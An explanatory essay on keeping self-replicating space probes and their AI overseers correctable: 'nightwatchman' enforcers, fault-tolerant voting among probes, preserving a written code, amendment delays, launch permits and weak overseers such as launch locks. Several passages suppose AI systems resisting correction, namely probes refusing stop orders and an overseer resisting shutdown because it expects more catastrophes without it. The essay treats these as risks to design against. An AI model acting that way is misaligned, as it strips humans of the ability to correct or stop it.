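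The third objection is that a nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility in its star system. Forethought accepts that this surveillance could make the future worse for people who value privacy or self-determination. Forethought would limit enforcement to harms on a galactic scale and let colonies otherwise govern themselves. Monitoring could be fairly lax for unpaid taxes but would have to be stricter for vacuum decay.

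Forethought would not trust any current government with this power. It supports the plan only if builders can give strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce the narrow code and nothing else. Otherwise, it says, "we would probably oppose it".

This condition is hard to reconcile with allowing updates. A nightwatchman that accepts every properly authorised change will enforce a much broader code once someone who has won or captured the authority to change it orders it to. Builders could make some limits impossible to update, but then nobody could correct a mistake in them.

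### Outvoting a faulty probe

Without a single powerful overseer, neighbouring probes could act together against any member that goes wrong. They would first have to agree on what to do, but a faulty probe may send different messages to different neighbours.

In 1980 the computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved how large such a group must be. If its members exchange unsigned messages and up to f of them may be faulty, the group needs at least

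3f + 1

members to be sure of agreement. It takes four probes to tolerate one faulty member and ten to tolerate three.

Three probes can't be guaranteed to agree on an order if one of them is faulty. Suppose probe A sends an order to B and C, which then compare what they received. B received an order to stop, but C reports an order to continue. Either C is misreporting or A sent conflicting orders, and B can't tell which. B has to stop, because A may be working correctly. But if A did send conflicting orders, C has to continue for the same reason, so two working probes end up disagreeing.

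Adding a fourth probe, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each compare three versions of A's order, the one it received from A and the two relayed by the others, and follow the majority. If A is working correctly, one faulty probe among the other three can't change the result. If A is faulty, the other three all hold the same versions and reach the same decision.

Signatures make agreement easier. If probe A signs two contradictory orders, probes B and C can compare them and expose the contradiction, so the sound probes can agree however many others are faulty. But a signature doesn't show that an order is wise. If the probes are voting on whether a planet is inhabited, the sound ones still have to outnumber the faulty ones, so a group with f faulty probes needs at least 2f + 1 members.

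These results all assume a limit on the number of faults, and a flaw shared by identical probes can exceed that limit at once. Suppose each of ten probes has a 1 percent chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, the chance of four or more, which is too many for a group of ten to tolerate, is about 1 in 500,000. If the fault is in a design they all share, the chance is 1 in 100, and adding more copies doesn't reduce it. For example, probes that share a wrong goal would all vote to continue, however many there were.

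The Ariane 5 rocket's first flight failed in 1996 because its main and backup navigation units ran the same faulty software. Both units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other when a number was too large for the space reserved for it. The Space Shuttle's designers had guarded against this kind of failure by running identical software on four computers and loading a fifth with backup software from a different company.

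Different designs are not fully independent either. In an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in 1986, students wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

Still, voting partly avoids Forethought's trade-off by letting each probe carry several different designs instead of spreading them across probes. Suppose each of three nightwatchmen has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, and any two can overrule the third. If the flaws are independent, the chance that two or more are flawed is about 0.03 percent. Every colony would have the same three designs, so none would depend on an unusually weak one.

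Voting aboard one probe is also much faster than voting between colonies. The standard method for unsigned messages takes f + 1 rounds to tolerate f faults, so colonies ten light-years apart would need 40 years to reach a decision that tolerates three. Computers on the same probe could do it in a fraction of a second.

Colonies that win a vote also have to enforce it. Stone considers limiting the resources any civilisation may own to less than the amount needed to cause a galactic disaster. If a civilisation exceeded the limit, its neighbours would join forces against it. But a few civilisations might decide that the limit was silly and pool their resources, and this would probably happen often among billions of civilisations. Forethought expects neighbours not to intervene, because punishing an aggressor is difficult and takes a lot of resources.

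### A written code and its amendments

A written code at least gives the probe a standard to follow when nobody answers. Keeping the text intact for a very long time is relatively easy. Suppose a probe stores 51 copies of a one-terabyte code, each bit has a 1 percent chance of flipping in a century, and the probe repairs every bit by majority vote at the end of each century. If the errors are independent, the chance that even one bit of the repaired code changes in a billion years is less than 1 in 10¹⁷.

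Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the much broader argument in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed values, and institutions that pursue them, for millions and perhaps trillions of years. Human institutions drift as their members die and successors reinterpret the rules, but an institution run by AI could store its values digitally and repair any damage. In an unfamiliar case, it could consult a stored mind that understood what the founders meant, and it could reset any part of itself that had begun to drift. Outsiders might still overthrow it, so the argument depends on the institution having enough economic and military power to defend itself.

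These methods could largely prevent probes from becoming less obedient with each generation. They would also preserve any mistake in the original code, so the builders need to write it much more carefully.

The groups in power on Earth may have to write the terms for space before they know enough. *Carving up the future* compares such decisions to the agreement by which Spain and Portugal divided the non-Christian world between them. The two countries had no maps, only accounts of a single voyage to the Caribbean. Brazilians speak Portuguese today because of that agreement. The terms for space might be settled just as quickly, long before anyone launches a self-replicating probe.

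Rules for amendment could let later generations repair such mistakes, but distance complicates them. A colony 100 light-years from home receives an amendment 900 years before one 1,000 light-years away. If the two deal with each other in the meantime, each may think the other is breaking the rules. Home can avoid this by setting a fixed date for the amendment to take effect, late enough for the farthest colony to have received it. If the farthest colony is 1,000 light-years away, the delay would be at least 1,000 years, which is acceptable for a tax rule but too long for an urgent safety warning.

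If amendments can only tighten the code, as with the limits on copying discussed earlier, a later government can't remove a safeguard. But over a very long time, mistaken restrictions would accumulate and nobody could lift them. It also isn't always clear which amendments tighten the code, since a stronger property right for one colony may mean less freedom for its neighbour.

Builders can also lock in less at the start. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* describes a plan, floated in the AI 2040 supplement, to distribute 10 percent of space resources now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium and so on. The critique instead favors allocating everything within 1,000 light-years first and leaving each further 1,000-light-year shell to a later decision. Its main concern is inequality, but this approach would also let people fix problems between rounds.

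A similar rule could keep self-replicating probes correctable. No factory would launch anything past the 1,000-light-year boundary without a signed permit from home. Barlow's exploration front, moving at about 0.9 percent of the speed of light, would take about 110,000 years to reach it. People at home could study reports from the colonies for most of that time and still send the permit before the probes needed it. If the probes travelled at nearly the speed of light, the first report from the boundary would reach home about 2,000 years after launch and the permit would reach the boundary after 3,000, so the expansion would pause for 2,000 years. If home disappeared before sending a permit, the probes would never expand past the boundary.

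### A probe that listens to reason

A probe might also find its own mistakes. Its home civilisation would send it reasons instead of orders, and the probe would change its plans if the reasons were good. A good argument doesn't depend on who sends it, so this would still work if the home civilisation had lost its cryptographic keys, and a different civilisation could make the same argument if the original one no longer existed.

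This works best for claims the probe can check. If engineers at home discover that a type of valve cracks after 50 years, the probe can inspect its own valves. Arguments about goals are much harder, because the probe would judge them by the goal it already has. It would accept an argument for avoiding inhabited planets only if it already cared about the inhabitants, or about what people wanted.

The opposing view is that advanced minds tend to reach the same moral conclusions. Stone considers this one of the strongest reasons to be less alarmed about settling the galaxy. Civilisations might converge because there are moral truths that any good reasoner can discover, or just because they have similar incentives and similarly designed AI systems. Separated civilisations would only need to agree not to take risks that could destroy everyone.

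If this is right, colonies could stay safe even after losing contact with home. But the idea is a poor basis for a first launch, because the best evidence for it would come from watching probes reason on their own for centuries, and by then nobody could recall them all. Good moral reasoning also may not come automatically with intelligence. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors agrees that making AI systems philosophically competent enough for such questions may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

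A probe that is open to argument is also easier to manipulate. Builders could limit the danger by letting unsigned arguments make the probe more cautious but never less. A stranger could then persuade it to pause, but not to lift its limit on copying. The probe might waste centuries on a false alarm, but that seems acceptable because it carries no passengers.

### Harvesting without settlers

Most of these difficulties are worse when a colony has its own inhabitants, who will develop their own plans. Stone attributes the danger to actors in space being powerful, numerous and divergent, which means they act independently and can come to want different things. Removing any one of these features would reduce the risk. One option is to send machines to harvest energy and materials from other stars but allow no independent civilisation outside the home system.

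This would make oversight much easier, because the machines could run a fixed program and an overseer could compare each copy with the original instead of judging its intentions. Surveillance would invade nobody's privacy. A harvester also doesn't need to be very intelligent, which mostly avoids the problem of a probe that understands a stop order and refuses it.

Even without a central overseer, the probes themselves would still be dangerous. They would occasionally make errors when copying themselves, and a thief with the right keys could redirect them. They would also control enormous amounts of energy with nobody nearby to notice a fault.

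The drawback is that nobody would live around those stars. Stone suggests that machines there could generate happiness directly, through computation, or store energy for some later project. Computers that can feel happiness can presumably also suffer, so generating happiness this way would again require an overseer that can recognise suffering. People could also live in virtual worlds with no means of affecting the universe outside, though this assumes that digital minds can have experiences, which some philosophers deny.

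None of this would restrain alien civilisations. Stone notes that if they exist, staying at home could leave the galaxy's future to them, which makes cautious strategies less attractive.

### Who corrects the overseer?

One objection to a local overseer is that builders who can't trust a probe to stay correctable for a million years would have to trust the overseer to do so instead. Forethought's version is also powerful enough to defeat everyone around it, and it may resist being switched off because it could expect more catastrophes once it stopped working.

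How serious this is depends on how much the overseer has to do. Stone quotes Jacob Watts, who imagines a distributed monitoring system that isn't very powerful itself but can alert others. A slightly stronger overseer would be a launch lock, a device that can only block the release of a new probe.

| Overseer | Its power | Worst result of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Warns others | A danger that nobody notices, or a false alarm |
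| Launch lock | Refuses to release new probes | An end to expansion, or a launch it should have stopped |
| Nightwatchman | Defeats anyone in the colony | Permanent misrule of every settled system |

If a launch lock fails open, the colony is no more dangerous than it would be without one. The lock is also simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly and perhaps prove correct. The objection therefore has little force against an alarm or a launch lock. A nightwatchman, however, can make things much worse than having none, and it has to identify mass suffering and threats to the universe, which nobody knows how to specify exactly.

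But a weak overseer can't control a strong colony. An intelligent colony with its own factory could build a rocket with no lock, and an alarm is useless if nobody nearby can respond. That is why Forethought gives its nightwatchman overwhelming power. A more capable and independent colony needs a more powerful overseer, which can do more damage if it is faulty.

Stone briefly considers a "back door" that might let someone trigger a galaxy-ending disaster if the governing system failed to prevent astronomical suffering. This would be a terrible safeguard in practice, because anyone who found it could use it, including the people the system was supposed to stop.

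A better precaution is to find the overseer's faults before it leaves. In a reply to a repost of *A nightwatchman on every probe*, a reader suggests letting people's resources grow tenfold at a time and studying the results before each further step. Everyone would have their share of a Dyson swarm, a vast set of collectors around the Sun, after about seven more steps. Signals cross the planetary part of the solar system in hours, so engineers could repair an overseer quickly while the engineers were still strong enough to overrule it.

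The trial can't safely include the final step, in which the overseer becomes stronger than everyone else. After that, people could switch it off only if it let them, and it might not behave as well as it did when it was weak. Builders could test a launch lock at full strength without this risk, so they should begin with harvesters simple enough for a launch lock to control. They should keep settlers within the solar system until someone can show that a more powerful overseer would still accept correction.
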